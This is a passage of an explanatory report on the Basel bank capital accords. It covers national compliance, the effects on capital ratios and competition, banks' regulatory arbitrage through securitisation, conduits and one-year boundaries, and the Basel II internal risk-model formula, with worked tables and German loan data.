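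- On banks' own models of credit risk, the EU received the grade "materially non-compliant". A bank that otherwise used internal models could permanently leave some loans out of them and apply standard weights, which for government debt could be zero. The EU also gave loans to small and medium-sized companies a lower weight than Basel allows.
- On the risk of dealing in derivatives, it received the lowest grade. If a bank has a swap with an airline and the airline's finances weaken, the swap loses value to the bank even though the airline has not defaulted. Basel III requires capital against that loss, but the EU exempted many contracts with companies and public bodies.

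Bruegel attributes these exceptions to politicians who wanted banks to keep lending to governments and companies during the euro crisis. The banks did not need the exceptions to meet the minimum. The EU authorities told the assessors that every bank in the sample remained well capitalised after correcting for differences in the definition of capital. The exceptions let banks hold less capital against favoured lending and made it harder for investors to judge a bank's strength by the Basel measure.

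The grade carried no penalty. The EU authorities praised the assessors' work but disputed some of their conclusions. On derivatives, they admitted the deviation but said it was hard to justify changing the law while the Committee was revising its own rule. The leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were much angrier, calling the Committee "a body that is working without legitimacy" and saying it could not alter decisions that European institutions had taken democratically. The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014) reported that Fitch, a credit rating agency, thought full compliance was important for restoring investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets, but difficult because it would mean amending EU legislation.

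Bruegel argued that the EU would lose influence by deviating, because a member that applies the agreed standards faithfully has more say in the next ones. It also feared that other countries would cite the EU's example to excuse their own deviations. These harms are real, but slower and more diffuse than losing access to New York and London. Nobody was likely to threaten the EU with that loss, since it was home to 14 of the 30 banks regulators considered most important to the global system. A peer review can show everyone that a large member has departed from the standard, but other members still have to decide whether to respond.

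### Japan's leniency in the 1990s

Japan's rules passed the Committee's review in 2012, but Japan had departed most from the first accord two decades earlier, largely in how officials applied the rules. According to Jackson and colleagues, unrealised gains on shares made up 93% of Japanese banks' second tier of capital in 1988, 70% in 1990 and only 40% in 1992, after the Tokyo stock market had collapsed.

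At first, Japanese banks responded largely as intended. Ito and Sasaki (2002) found in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* that between 1990 and 1993, banks with lower capital ratios tended to lend less and issue more subordinated debt, which also counted in the second tier. But as borrowers failed, the banks also needed to write off bad loans, which would directly reduce their capital.

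A supervisor can spare a bank from having to raise capital or shrink its assets by letting it delay writing off bad loans. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 80, and has lent 30 to companies that will never repay. If it records the loss, it has capital of 50 against assets of 970, a ratio of 5.2%. To get back to 8%, it must raise nearly 28 of new capital or cut its risk-weighted assets by more than a third. If the supervisor lets it keep valuing the loans at 30, it still reports 8% and the accord doesn't require it to do either, although it is no more able to absorb losses than if it had recorded this one.

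Tamura describes a policy of this kind towards bad loans, followed in 1998 by political intervention to change the regulatory and accounting rules. In 1988 the Committee had refused to count hidden gains on banks' premises as capital. The Land Revaluation Law, one of the 1998 measures, let banks include gains on their land in their accounts, which raised their regulatory capital without any new money from investors. Allen and Chakraborty (2007), in *Revisiting the Level Playing Field*, treat the law as a departure from the international requirements.

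Tamura concludes that Japan fell short of the spirit of the accord throughout the 1990s because it lacked both the capacity and the will to comply. In 1987 the Ministry of Finance had used foreign pressure to overcome opposition from its own banks. That pressure helped little once the rule had to be administered at home, where vested interests that had failed to block it could obstruct it from within. Market pressure did not secure compliance either, which counts against Simmons's view that market incentives are the main reason governments comply. The example of the bank with 30 of bad loans also suggests a more defensible motive. If many banks had admitted their losses at once and cut lending by a third, the slump would have been worse. Any government would be tempted to be lenient for the same reason, most of all when banks most need the capital.

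Some countries used their national discretion to be stricter. British and American supervisors set requirements above 8% for individual banks, and Switzerland adopted stricter risk weights. *Market Reaction to National Discretion in Implementing the Basle Accord* (Wagster, Kolari and Cooper, 1996) studied how bank values responded when countries announced how they would use their discretion. The announcements moved share values, but taken together they did not systematically favour any country's banks. This is reassuring about the choices the accord openly allowed, but the finding does not cover leniency that supervisors did not announce.

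### What happened to capital ratios

Jackson and colleagues had data on the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets at banks in the twelve countries from 1988 to 1996. The table shows the spread of the national averages, in per cent.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the countries | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| Lowest country | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Highest country | 11.9 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
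| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Countries whose average capital ratios were near or below the 8% minimum in 1988 raised them much more than countries that started well above it. By 1992 every national average exceeded the minimum.

A bank can raise its capital ratio by adding capital or by reducing its risk-weighted assets, for instance by lending less. To find out which method banks had used, Jackson and colleagues examined 96 cases, each covering one country's banking sector in one year from 1989 to 1996. Capital rose in 92% of cases and risk-weighted assets rose in 76%, so banks were usually adding capital and expanding at the same time. In 19% of cases, capital rose while risk-weighted assets shrank. The combination regulators would most have feared, in which capital fell while risk-weighted assets grew, occurred in 3%.

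It is harder to show that the accord caused the increase. Investors might have demanded more capital anyway after the losses of the 1980s, and no similar group of countries stayed outside to serve as a comparison. Researchers therefore compared banks close to the minimum with banks well above it. If the rule mattered, the banks near the minimum should have raised their ratios faster. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, they generally did:

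- Ediz, Michael and Perraudin followed 94 British banks from late 1989 to late 1995. Banks close to their own requirement raised their ratios by 0.44 percentage points a quarter more than the rest.
- Aggarwal and Jacques found a gap of 2 to 8 points a year among American banks between 1991 and 1993. A new law also obliged supervisors to act against weak banks in those years, so the accord cannot take all the credit.
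- Rime studied 154 Swiss banks from 1989 to 1995 and found an effect that was statistically significant but very small.

This design does not separate pressure from supervisors from pressure from investors, who also worry when a bank is short of capital. Jackson and colleagues accept that none of the studies settles the question, but older American work offers a hint. Before 1981 American supervisors assessed capital case by case without a formal minimum, and two of three studies of that period found that falling short of the supervisor's assessment made no clear difference to how fast a bank added capital. Japan's unenforced 10% guideline had been similarly ineffective. So it seems likely that a firm, published minimum led weak banks to raise their capital ratios, probably in part by showing investors which banks were weak.

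It is less clear whether banks under pressure also cut lending enough to harm the economy. In the United States, critics blamed the new rule for a credit shortage in the early 1990s. Berger and Udell tested this with data from 1979 to 1992 and found that lending on commercial property slowed more at banks with high capital ratios than at those with low ones. Only three of the six kinds of loan they examined fitted the critics' explanation.

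The evidence from Japan is stronger because Peek and Rosengren separated the supply of loans from the demand for them. When share prices fall in Tokyo, Japanese banks lose capital, but Japanese companies may also want to borrow less, so either could cause lending in Japan to fall. Companies in the United States have little reason to borrow less because of the Tokyo market. Peek and Rosengren found that Japanese banks' American operations, especially their branches, still lent less when it fell, because the banks were short of capital.

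### Equal ratios, unequal competition

The accord did less for competitive equality. Countries' average capital ratios moved closer together until 1992 and then spread out again. A minimum can do little to prevent that, since it raises the lowest ratios but leaves other countries free to go higher. Even two banks with identical ratios may not compete on equal terms. *In Search of a Level Playing Field* (Scott and Iwahara, 1995) concluded that the accord had not significantly levelled competition between American and Japanese banks, because the two countries still differed in their safety nets for banks, accounting, tax and regulatory approach.

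State backing may matter most. Suppose two banks each have 8 of capital and 92 of debt. Lenders charge the first 5% because they expect the state to rescue it, and charge the second 5.5%. The first bank saves 0.46 a year on every 100 of assets, and the capital ratio does not remove that advantage. Accounting differences affect the ratio itself, because banks in a country that lets them recognise losses late will report higher capital for the same loans. Tax rules change how much profit a bank keeps and what it costs to build reserves.

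Shareholders' expectations also differed between countries, so equal capital ratios could leave American banks at a substantial disadvantage. Zimmer and McCauley, cited by Jackson and colleagues, estimated that between 1984 and 1990 bank shareholders required a return after inflation of 12% in the United States and 3.2% in Japan. The accord requires at least 4 of core capital behind a company loan of 100. At those rates, an American bank would have to earn 0.48 a year for its shareholders on such a loan and a Japanese bank 0.13, a difference of 0.35 for every 100 lent. Raising core capital to 8 in both countries would have doubled the gap if the required returns had stayed the same. Those returns would probably have changed somewhat, because a bank with more capital benefits less from state backing, and estimates of this kind are uncertain.

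Investors apparently did not expect the accord to hurt Japanese banks. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, examined the shares of 57 banks from seven countries around eighteen announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. Wagster estimated how each share normally moved with the market and attributed any further movement around an announcement to the news. Over the eighteen announcements together, shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63%, while bank shareholders in the other six countries saw no significant overall effect. Wagster inferred that the accord had failed to remove the Japanese banks' advantage in funding costs.

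A capital rule could at best have been harmless to these banks, so it cannot explain a gain of nearly a third. Wagster argues that the agreement defused political hostility towards them, which protected the market share they had already won. This fits the earlier point that Japan was comparing the accord with exclusion from New York and London. But the figure adds up share-price movements over eighteen months, when other news also affected the banks. An earlier study by Cooper, Kolari and Wagster, which covered 27 banks in four countries and twelve of the announcements, found losses for American, British and Canadian banks and no clear result for Japanese ones. Quillin, in a chapter on how Japan implemented the accord, also says that markets saw it as a victory for the Japanese banks, but he draws partly on Wagster's results, so this is not independent support.

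If the Americans' main purpose was to curb Japanese competition, the accord was a disappointment. It seems to have done more to strengthen weak banks than to equalise competition between countries.

### What the rule cost banks

*The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement* (Eyssell and Arshadi, 1990) found that shares in large American banks fell when regulators announced their plans for the accord, and that the banks furthest below the proposed minimum lost most. Studies of how investors reacted when banks then sold new shares have conflicting results. Cornett and Tehranian examined 491 security issues between 1983 and 1989, and found that investors reacted less badly to share issues that banks needed to meet the minimum than to voluntary ones. Laderman examined 44 share issues between 1989 and 1992, and found that share prices fell by 1.6% on average but by 2.74% for the ten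 banks with low capital.

A fall in a bank's share price measures a loss to its shareholders, which may be someone else's gain. Jackson and colleagues point out that bank shares might have fallen because the banks could no longer benefit as much from the official safety net. Admati and Hellwig similarly argue that much of the cost of capital requirements to a bank is the loss of tax relief and state guarantees that taxpayers had been paying for.

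The dispute affects how to read the best-known official estimate. In August 2010, in *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements*, the Committee calculated that each extra percentage point of capital against risk-weighted assets would raise lending rates by about 0.13 percentage points, or $260 a year on a $200,000 loan. It assumed that a bank's shareholders would demand the same return and its lenders the same interest however safe the bank became, and that the bank would pass the whole cost on to borrowers. Admati and Hellwig reject the assumptions about shareholders and lenders. If investors accept less from a safer bank, lending rates rise by less than 0.13 points, and most of the remaining increase reflects subsidies the bank has lost. Borrowers who pay more are worse off either way, but whether society is worse off depends on how much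 of that money had been coming from taxpayers.

Evidence from Basel III gives Admati and Hellwig some support. In *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*, a speech he gave as head of the Bank for International Settlements, Hernández de Cos (2026) reported that large international banks had raised their equity from 3.5% of total assets in 2011 to 6.1%, which cut their ratio of assets to equity from about 29 to 16. Their cost of capital fell after the reforms, most of all at banks that had started with low ratios, as one would expect if investors charge safer banks less. His institution hosts the Basel Committee, so he has an interest in the reforms' success. Banks were also recovering from a crisis in those years, but recovery alone does not easily explain the larger fall at weaker banks.

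The first accord was a much less demanding test. The average ratio in 1988 was already above 8%, banks had more than four years to comply, and half the capital could come from the cheaper second tier. The limit was not very restrictive for most banks, so its modest cost is little guide to what a severe one would have cost. Jackson and colleagues add that by the late 1990s the largest banks had learned to raise their ratios on paper, which further reduced the accord's cost to them but also removed part of its protection.

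Basel III restricted some banks, at least for a time. Hernández de Cos cites studies in which banks facing higher requirements lent less in the short term, perhaps because their managers preferred that to raising capital. Total bank lending still grew in most countries while the reforms took effect. Banks with spare capital took over some of the business, as did lenders outside the banking rules.

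## How banks got round fixed risk weights

The first accord gave a loan to a private company a risk weight of 100%, whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. The Basel Committee admitted that its five weights involved "broad-brush judgements" and warned banks not to rely on them when pricing loans. Banks continued to judge risk for themselves. When the accord required more capital than they thought a loan warranted, they had a reason to get rid of the loan, or at least to remove it from the capital calculation.

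By the late 1990s, the largest banks had learned to raise their capital ratios on paper through regulatory arbitrage, which means rearranging business to lower a capital requirement without a matching fall in risk.

### Keeping the riskier loan

The oldest method, known as cherry-picking, needs no special contracts. Suppose two companies each want to borrow 100. A rating agency rates the first BBB and the second BB, a weaker grade. The accord requires the bank to hold capital of 8 against each loan, and the bank borrows the other 92 at 4%. The interest rates and losses in this example are invented.

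| | Stronger company | Weaker company |
|---|---|---|
| Interest received | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Expected loss | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Interest on the bank's debt | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Expected profit | 1.12 | 1.72 |
| Return on capital of 8 | 14% | 21.5% |

The bank earns more by lending to the weaker company, and its capital ratio is the same whichever loan it makes. If the accord had required capital of 12 against the weaker loan, the return would have been 15.7%, and most of the advantage would have disappeared. A bank that already owns both loans can get the same result by selling the safer one.

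Economists disagreed about how much banks would shift towards riskier assets within a risk category. Koehn and Santomero showed in a simple model that a uniform capital requirement could cause such a shift. Keeley and Furlong replied that a bank with a diversified portfolio would take less risk.

The data did not settle whether fixed risk weights led banks to hold riskier assets. Sheldon estimated the riskiness of 219 banks' assets from 1987 to 1994 and found that it rose at American banks, whether or not they had raised their capital ratios. It fell at Japanese banks, although most of them had raised theirs. Jackson and colleagues, who reviewed this work, thought that neither side of the debate had reliable evidence. Researchers had no direct measure of how risky a bank's loans were within each of the accord's categories, so a shift from BBB to BB borrowers, which left the capital ratio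 unchanged, was also hard for them to detect.

### Selling the loans and keeping the losses

In a securitisation, a bank sells a pool of loans to a separate company set up for the purpose, which pays for them by selling securities to investors. A pool of $100 in corporate loans required $8 of capital while the bank owned it. If the bank sold $96 to investors and kept a $4 claim that absorbed the first losses, it needed only $4 of capital, because American rules required a dollar of capital for each dollar of loss a bank agreed to bear in this way.

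If 3 of the loans go bad, the bank loses 3, the same as if it had kept the whole pool. Investors lose nothing until losses pass 4. If the bank expected to lose about 1 on the pool, it still bears nearly all of that expected loss.

The sale does protect the bank against a disaster, because the bank can lose at most 4, which its remaining 4 of capital covers. If 10 of the loans go bad, investors lose the other 6. The danger is that the bank can use the 4 of capital it has freed to securitise a second pool on the same terms. It then bears the first losses on 200 of loans with the capital that used to support 100. A loss of 3 on each pool leaves it with 2 of its original 8, whereas a loss of 3 on its single pool before the first sale would have left it with 5.

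The protection the bank gets in return depends on how likely losses above 4 are. Jackson and colleagues report that, for consumer loans and better commercial loans, a bank could often keep less than 4% of the pool and still get investment-grade ratings for the securities it sold. Such ratings usually implied that investors were taking on very little credit risk. Jackson and colleagues regard most of these deals as a sophisticated form of cherry-picking, in which the bank sells the safest claims on its loans instead of the safest loans.

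Banks could reduce the requirement much further, because the dollar-for-dollar charge applied only to loans the bank had once owned. If the separate company made the loans itself and the bank guaranteed the first 4 of losses, American rules treated the guarantee as an ordinary loan of 4, which required capital of 8% of 4, or 0.32.

| Arrangement for 100 of company loans | Capital required | Bank's loss if 3 goes bad |
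|---|---|---|
| The bank keeps the loans | 8 | 3 |
| The bank sells the loans and bears the first 4 of losses | 4 | 3 |
| A separate company makes the loans and the bank guarantees the first 4 of losses | 0.32 | 3 |

Some banks needed no capital because they replaced the guarantee with contract terms that supervisors did not count as an exposure. One such term requires early repayment to investors if the loans start to perform badly.

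Nobody could measure the full extent of this arbitrage from published accounts. Jackson and colleagues report a rough estimate by Federal Reserve staff for the ten largest American bank holding companies. In March 1998 these companies had more than $200 billion of securities outstanding from programmes of this kind, not counting mortgages. That was more than 12% of their risk-weighted assets on average, and close to 25% for several of them. The estimate leaves out plain cherry-picking and deals that used derivatives, but includes securitisations that banks would have done anyway. In Europe, new issues by banks and other firms grew from $8.5 billion in 1995 to more than $41 billion in 1997.

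Regulators knew about the problem by then. As chairman of the Federal Reserve, Greenspan (1998) said in his speech *The Role of Capital in Optimal Banking Supervision and Regulation* that capital standards were under their most intense scrutiny since the accord was negotiated.

### Boundaries at one year

Several of the accord's categories depended on time. A loan to a bank outside the OECD carried a weight of 20% if it had a year or less to run and 100% if it had longer. The Basel Committee wanted to keep the short-term interbank market working smoothly, and it saw longer cross-border loans as riskier. A new 13-month loan of 100 to such a bank therefore needed capital of 8, while an 11-month loan of the same size needed 1.6.

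The risk weight on loans to OECD banks didn't depend on the length of the loan. When researchers paired OECD countries with equally rated non-OECD countries, they found that lending to the non-OECD countries was more concentrated in short loans. The Cato Institute claims that the accord contributed to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 by encouraging short-term lending between banks. The paired comparison supports the claim that the accord encouraged such lending, but it can't show how much the shorter loans contributed to the crisis.

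The one-year boundary for commitments to lend had larger consequences. Banks had to hold capital of 4 against a commitment of more than a year to lend 100 to a company, and none against a commitment of up to a year. The Committee used length "broadly as a proxy for higher risk" and thought the risk of the shorter commitments too small to bother with. A bank could therefore commit to lend for 364 days, hold no capital against it, and renew the commitment each year. Its customer had much the same assurance as under a longer contract, provided the bank kept renewing.

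### Credit lines to off-balance-sheet vehicles

Banks' most costly use of short commitments was to support conduits. A conduit is a legally separate company that a bank, its sponsor, sets up to hold assets such as mortgage securities. Conduits typically bought assets with a life of three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, short-term debt that matured in 30 days or less, so they had to sell new paper every few weeks to repay the old.

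The investors were mostly money market funds, which wanted something very safe, so the sponsor promised to pay off maturing paper if the conduit could not sell more. Regulators distinguished two versions of this promise:

- A credit guarantee obliged the sponsor to pay whatever happened to the conduit's assets. It needed as much capital as owning the assets, or 8 per 100 at full weight.
- A liquidity guarantee obliged the sponsor to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took it to cover a temporary shortage of cash and not bad loans. In the United States and most of Europe it originally needed no capital, and from 2004 American banks needed a tenth of the full amount, or 0.8 per 100.

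In practice the two promises protected investors almost equally. Contracts usually defined default as a fall in the assets' credit rating below investment grade, or a rise in late payments past a set level. Both tend to happen slowly, but half of the outstanding paper matured within 28 days. An investor who saw trouble coming could let the paper mature and collect the full amount from the sponsor before the assets were officially in default. If the assets had fallen in value from 100 to 90 by then, the sponsor lost 10.

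*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) uses Moody's reports to cover practically every conduit from 2001 to 2009. On 1 January 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61%. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital.

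On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas suspended withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's benchmark rate. Many investors stopped buying new paper, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

Acharya and colleagues then checked which investors got their money back, comparing the two strong guarantees with two weaker arrangements. In one, extendible notes let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, which gave the assets more time to default before investors were repaid. In the other, structured investment vehicles also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee.

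| Type of guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Overall, 97.5% of the commercial paper did not default. The size of the losses is less certain because few sponsors published them. If the assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and outside investors $1.7 billion. If the assets lost 15%, sponsors lost $204 billion and outside investors $5.2 billion. Both loss rates are assumptions, but the split between sponsors and investors comes from the record of repayments. State Street, which did publish its losses, lost about 23% before tax on its conduit assets, by the researchers' calculation.

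Large banks could generally survive losses on this scale, though they entered the rest of the crisis weaker. The losses were too large for some smaller banks, such as Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank. It had core capital of $1.3 billion and conduits with $12.5 billion of paper, so a loss of little more than 10% on those assets would have used up all its core capital. It needed a rescue on 17 August, eight days after the run began.

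American banks also had to meet a separate minimum ratio of capital to total assets, which did not use risk weights. They got round it by keeping conduits off their balance sheets. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles, and after it collapsed in 2001, the American accounting authorities moved to put conduits on their sponsors' balance sheets. They made an exception where an outsider bore the conduit's expected loss. That loss was tiny, judging by past defaults, so sponsors sold notes covering roughly 0.1% of assets and kept the rest of the risk. Citibank restructured two large conduits this way and was left with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

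### Telling arbitrage from a real transfer of risk

Banks had legitimate reasons to securitise loans. Securitisation could give them cheaper debt and a wider range of lenders, and Jackson and colleagues say that in many cases such motives were the only ones. Where investors knowingly accepted the risk of loss, it was right for the bank to face a lower capital requirement. It can also be useful for a bank to keep part of the risk, because a bank that will bear losses has a reason to check the assets carefully, and it often knows more about them than outside investors do.

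A second defence, that the weights were too high for good borrowers, is fair for a single loan but fails for the bank as a whole, because the bank chooses which errors to correct. Suppose a safe loan needs capital of 4 and a risky one needs 12, but the accord requires 8 for each. A bank that owns both holds 16, which matches their total risk. If it moves the safe loan out of the calculation, it corrects the excess on that loan but has no reason to correct the shortfall on the risky one. That leaves it with 8 of capital where it needs 12.

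The repayment record is the best evidence of whether banks had really transferred the risk, since it shows who bore the losses when the assets went bad. Investors would have taken a good part of the losses in a real transfer, but those with liquidity guarantees took none. Share prices are also consistent with banks having kept the risk. Between 8 and 10 August 2007, a bank whose conduits had issued paper equal to its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more of its share value than a similar bank without conduits, and there was no significant difference in the seven months before.

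That record shows that the risk stayed with the banks, but it does not prove that capital rules were the reason. For motive, Acharya and colleagues rely on several comparisons of unequal strength:

- **Choice of guarantee.** Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules, mainly used liquidity guarantees. Sponsors that were not banks were far less likely to, and did not use them more after American regulators confirmed the low charge in 2004. This seems hard to explain without the difference in capital.
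- **Countries without the discount.** Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in conduits as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, and their banks may have differed in other ways.
- **Timing.** The market stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and grew again from late 2004, after the regulators' decision. The dates fit, though Enron's collapse could also have put investors off for a time.
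- **Thinly capitalised banks.** Among 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006, banks had more liquidity-guaranteed paper when their equity was low relative to total assets. There was no such pattern for credit guarantees, which saved no capital. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because paper with credit guarantees averaged only 1.8% of a bank's equity, against 25% for liquidity guarantees, and left little to find.

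The few banks that disclosed their income from conduits earned about 0.1% of the conduits' assets a year. Under the full requirement, they would have needed capital equal to 8% of those assets. If that capital cost 5 percentage points more than safe debt, it would have added 0.4% of assets to annual costs, and the conduits would have lost money. Admati and Hellwig argue that shareholders might accept a lower return from a safer bank, but even a quarter of that extra cost would have removed the profit.

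This is strong evidence that most conduits with liquidity guarantees were regulatory arbitrage, but it does not apply to every securitisation. Holders of extendible notes and of paper issued by structured investment vehicles bore some losses, and the estimates from the 1990s did not separate arbitrage from other motives for securitising.

### Why business collects on the cheap side of a boundary

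Nearly identical transactions can face very different capital requirements if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary between two risk categories. A 13-month loan to a bank carries nearly the same risk as an 11-month loan to the same bank, but needs five times as much capital. A bank gains by moving a transaction across the boundary whenever this saves more than it costs to restructure the deal. If capital costs 5% a year more than debt, cutting the requirement from 8 to zero per 100 of exposure saves 0.4 a year, so the bank will pay lawyers and rating agencies up to that amount.

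The size of the step at the boundary therefore matters more than how sensible the categories are on average. A later change to the accord created an especially large step. From 1997, a three-month loan to a top-rated company required capital of 8%, but if the bank held the same company's three-month commercial paper in its trading account, the charge for that company's risk could be 0.25%.

Getting round risk weights also becomes cheaper with practice. The first securitisation of a new kind needs new contracts and a lot of legal work, which later ones can copy. In 1999 Jackson and colleagues expected credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, to cut the cost further and make arbitrage affordable for more banks. An unchanged rule can therefore become less effective each year.

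The movement also changes what each category contains. Short commitments may well have been low-risk in 1988, when the Committee exempted them. But the exemption gave banks a reason to write short commitments that carried the full credit risk of a pool of mortgages, which made the category riskier on average. Acharya and colleagues link the banks' healthy-looking capital ratios to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control.

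Dropping the weights does not remove every boundary, since even a plain ratio of capital to assets needs a rule about which assets belong to the bank. Adding more risk categories narrows the difference in required capital between one category and the next, so banks gain less by moving assets across a boundary, but supervisors have more boundaries to watch. A requirement that rose smoothly with risk would remove the boundaries between categories, but somebody would have to estimate the risk of every loan, and the people who knew most about the loans worked for the banks.

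## How banks lowered requirements through their own risk models

Basel II, published in June 2004, let banks estimate the risk of each loan themselves. A bank could use the standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights and a loan to an unrated company still carried a weight of 100%, or it could ask its supervisor to approve an internal model. A bank with an approved model estimated how likely each borrower was to default and put the estimate into a formula that gave each loan its own risk weight.

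### Why the Committee accepted banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee wanted capital requirements that followed risk much more closely than five fixed weights could. It expected better risk management by banks to be one of the reform's main benefits. It kept the 8% minimum and meant to leave the total capital in the banking system roughly unchanged. But it acknowledged that it also wanted to encourage banks to adopt the more advanced methods, so the design included slightly lower capital requirements for banks that used models.

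Banks had to meet a long list of conditions before supervisors would accept their estimates. In Germany, for example, a bank had to show that it had used a model in its own business for at least three years. This is a sensible test, because a bank that sets its interest rates with a bad model loses money. But the test protects the supervisor only if the bank reports the same risk estimates that it uses to price its loans.

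Internal models also made competitive equality harder to achieve. Two banks that made the same loan needed the same capital under the first accord, but under Basel II they could need different amounts even if both followed the rules. The Committee saw the problem and set up a group of supervisors to make national practice more consistent.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

The formula for a loan to a company has four inputs:

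- The probability of default is the chance that the borrower defaults within a year.
- The loss given default is the share of the debt that the bank would fail to recover, for instance by selling collateral. Banks have to estimate it for a recession, when collateral is worth less.
- The exposure at default is the amount the borrower would owe at that point. If a customer has drawn 60 of a credit line of 100, and the bank expects it to draw 30 more before defaulting, the exposure is 90.
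- The maturity is the time the loan has left to run.

In the foundation version of the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimates only the probability of default and uses standard values for the other three inputs. In the advanced version, it estimates all four.

*An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) distinguishes expected losses from unexpected ones. If a borrower has a 1% probability of default and the bank would lose 45% of the debt, the expected loss on a loan of 100 is 0.45 a year. Banks are supposed to cover this from interest and provisions, as an ordinary cost of lending. Capital is for unexpected losses, in the occasional year when losses are far higher.

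To estimate the losses in such a year, the Committee assumed that a company defaults when its assets become worth less than it owes. The value of those assets depends partly on the state of the economy, which affects all borrowers at once, and partly on the company's own fortunes. Capital per unit of exposure is

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

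PD is the probability of default, LGD the loss given default and M the maturity in years. N is the standard normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. G(PD) measures how far the company's assets must fall before it defaults. G(0.999) is about 3.09 and represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand should be worse. R measures how strongly the borrower depends on the economy. For a large company, R is very nearly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 0.24 for the safest borrowers towards 0.12 for the riskiest.

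The N term is therefore the probability that the company defaults in a terrible year. The formula multiplies it by the loss given default, subtracts the expected loss and adjusts for maturity. Longer loans need more capital because the borrower has more time to deteriorate. The size of this adjustment depends on b, which equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)². It is largest for safe borrowers because they have the most room to get worse.

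The table shows the calculation for a loan of 100 to a large company, with a loss given default of 45% and a maturity of 2.5 years. In one column the bank reports a default probability of 1%, and in the other it reports 0.5%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the economy, R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default probability in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year | 6.31 | 4.40 |
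| Expected loss, subtracted | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Maturity adjustment, multiplied | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital required | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Risk weight (capital × 12.5) | 92% | 70% |

The last step multiplies by 12.5 because capital must be 8% of risk-weighted assets. Both results match the 92.32% and 69.61% in the Committee's table *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, from its 2006 edition of Basel II. By reporting half the default probability, the bank cuts its required capital by about a quarter.

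Under the advanced version, a bank can also reduce the requirement through its other estimates. Capital is proportional to the loss given default, so reporting 30% instead of 45% cuts the requirement by another third. The two changes together bring it down from 7.4 to 3.7, even though the borrower and the loan have not changed.

A small change in the estimated default probability affects the risk weight most when the borrower already looks safe. In the Committee's table, lowering the estimate from 0.10% to 0.05% reduces the weight from about 30% to 20%. Lowering a 5% estimate by the same amount would reduce the weight by only about half a percentage point.

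The 99.9% confidence level means a bank's losses should exceed its capital only once in a thousand years on average. The Committee chose this high level partly to leave a margin for errors in banks' estimates. A bank that understates its risk reduces that margin. Suppose a bank owns a great many loans with a true default probability of 1% and reports 0.5% for all of them. Under the formula's assumptions, and leaving out the maturity adjustment, its losses would exceed its capital and provisions about once in 250 years.

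All of this also depends on the formula being roughly right about extreme years. Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, recalls that in August 2007 Goldman Sachs suffered several losses in a row that its own models put at 25 standard deviations, a size that should occur once in 10^135 years under those models.

The Basel Committee has revised the approach since 2004, but its current rulebook chapter on these formulas, *IRB approach*, still starts from the same four inputs.

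### What German banks reported

If a bank estimates default probabilities well, its estimates should match the share of its borrowers that default, averaged over good and bad years. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested banks' estimates this way, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use internal models, because the systems were expensive, but those 45 banks accounted for about half of the loans.

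These banks could not switch all their loans at once. Each bank divided its loans into portfolios, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, and submitted a timetable of up to five years for switching them. A bank could switch a portfolio only after supervisors had approved its model, and it had to switch every loan in the portfolio together.

Between 2008 and 2012, the same bank therefore had some portfolios with approved models and others still awaiting approval. It reported default probabilities for both, but a lower estimate reduced required capital only in the approved portfolios, because fixed weights still applied to the others.

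| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Approved portfolios | Waiting portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported default probability | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average risk weight under the model formula | 49.0% | 59.0% |
| Loss first recorded on the loans | 0.51% | 0.49% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

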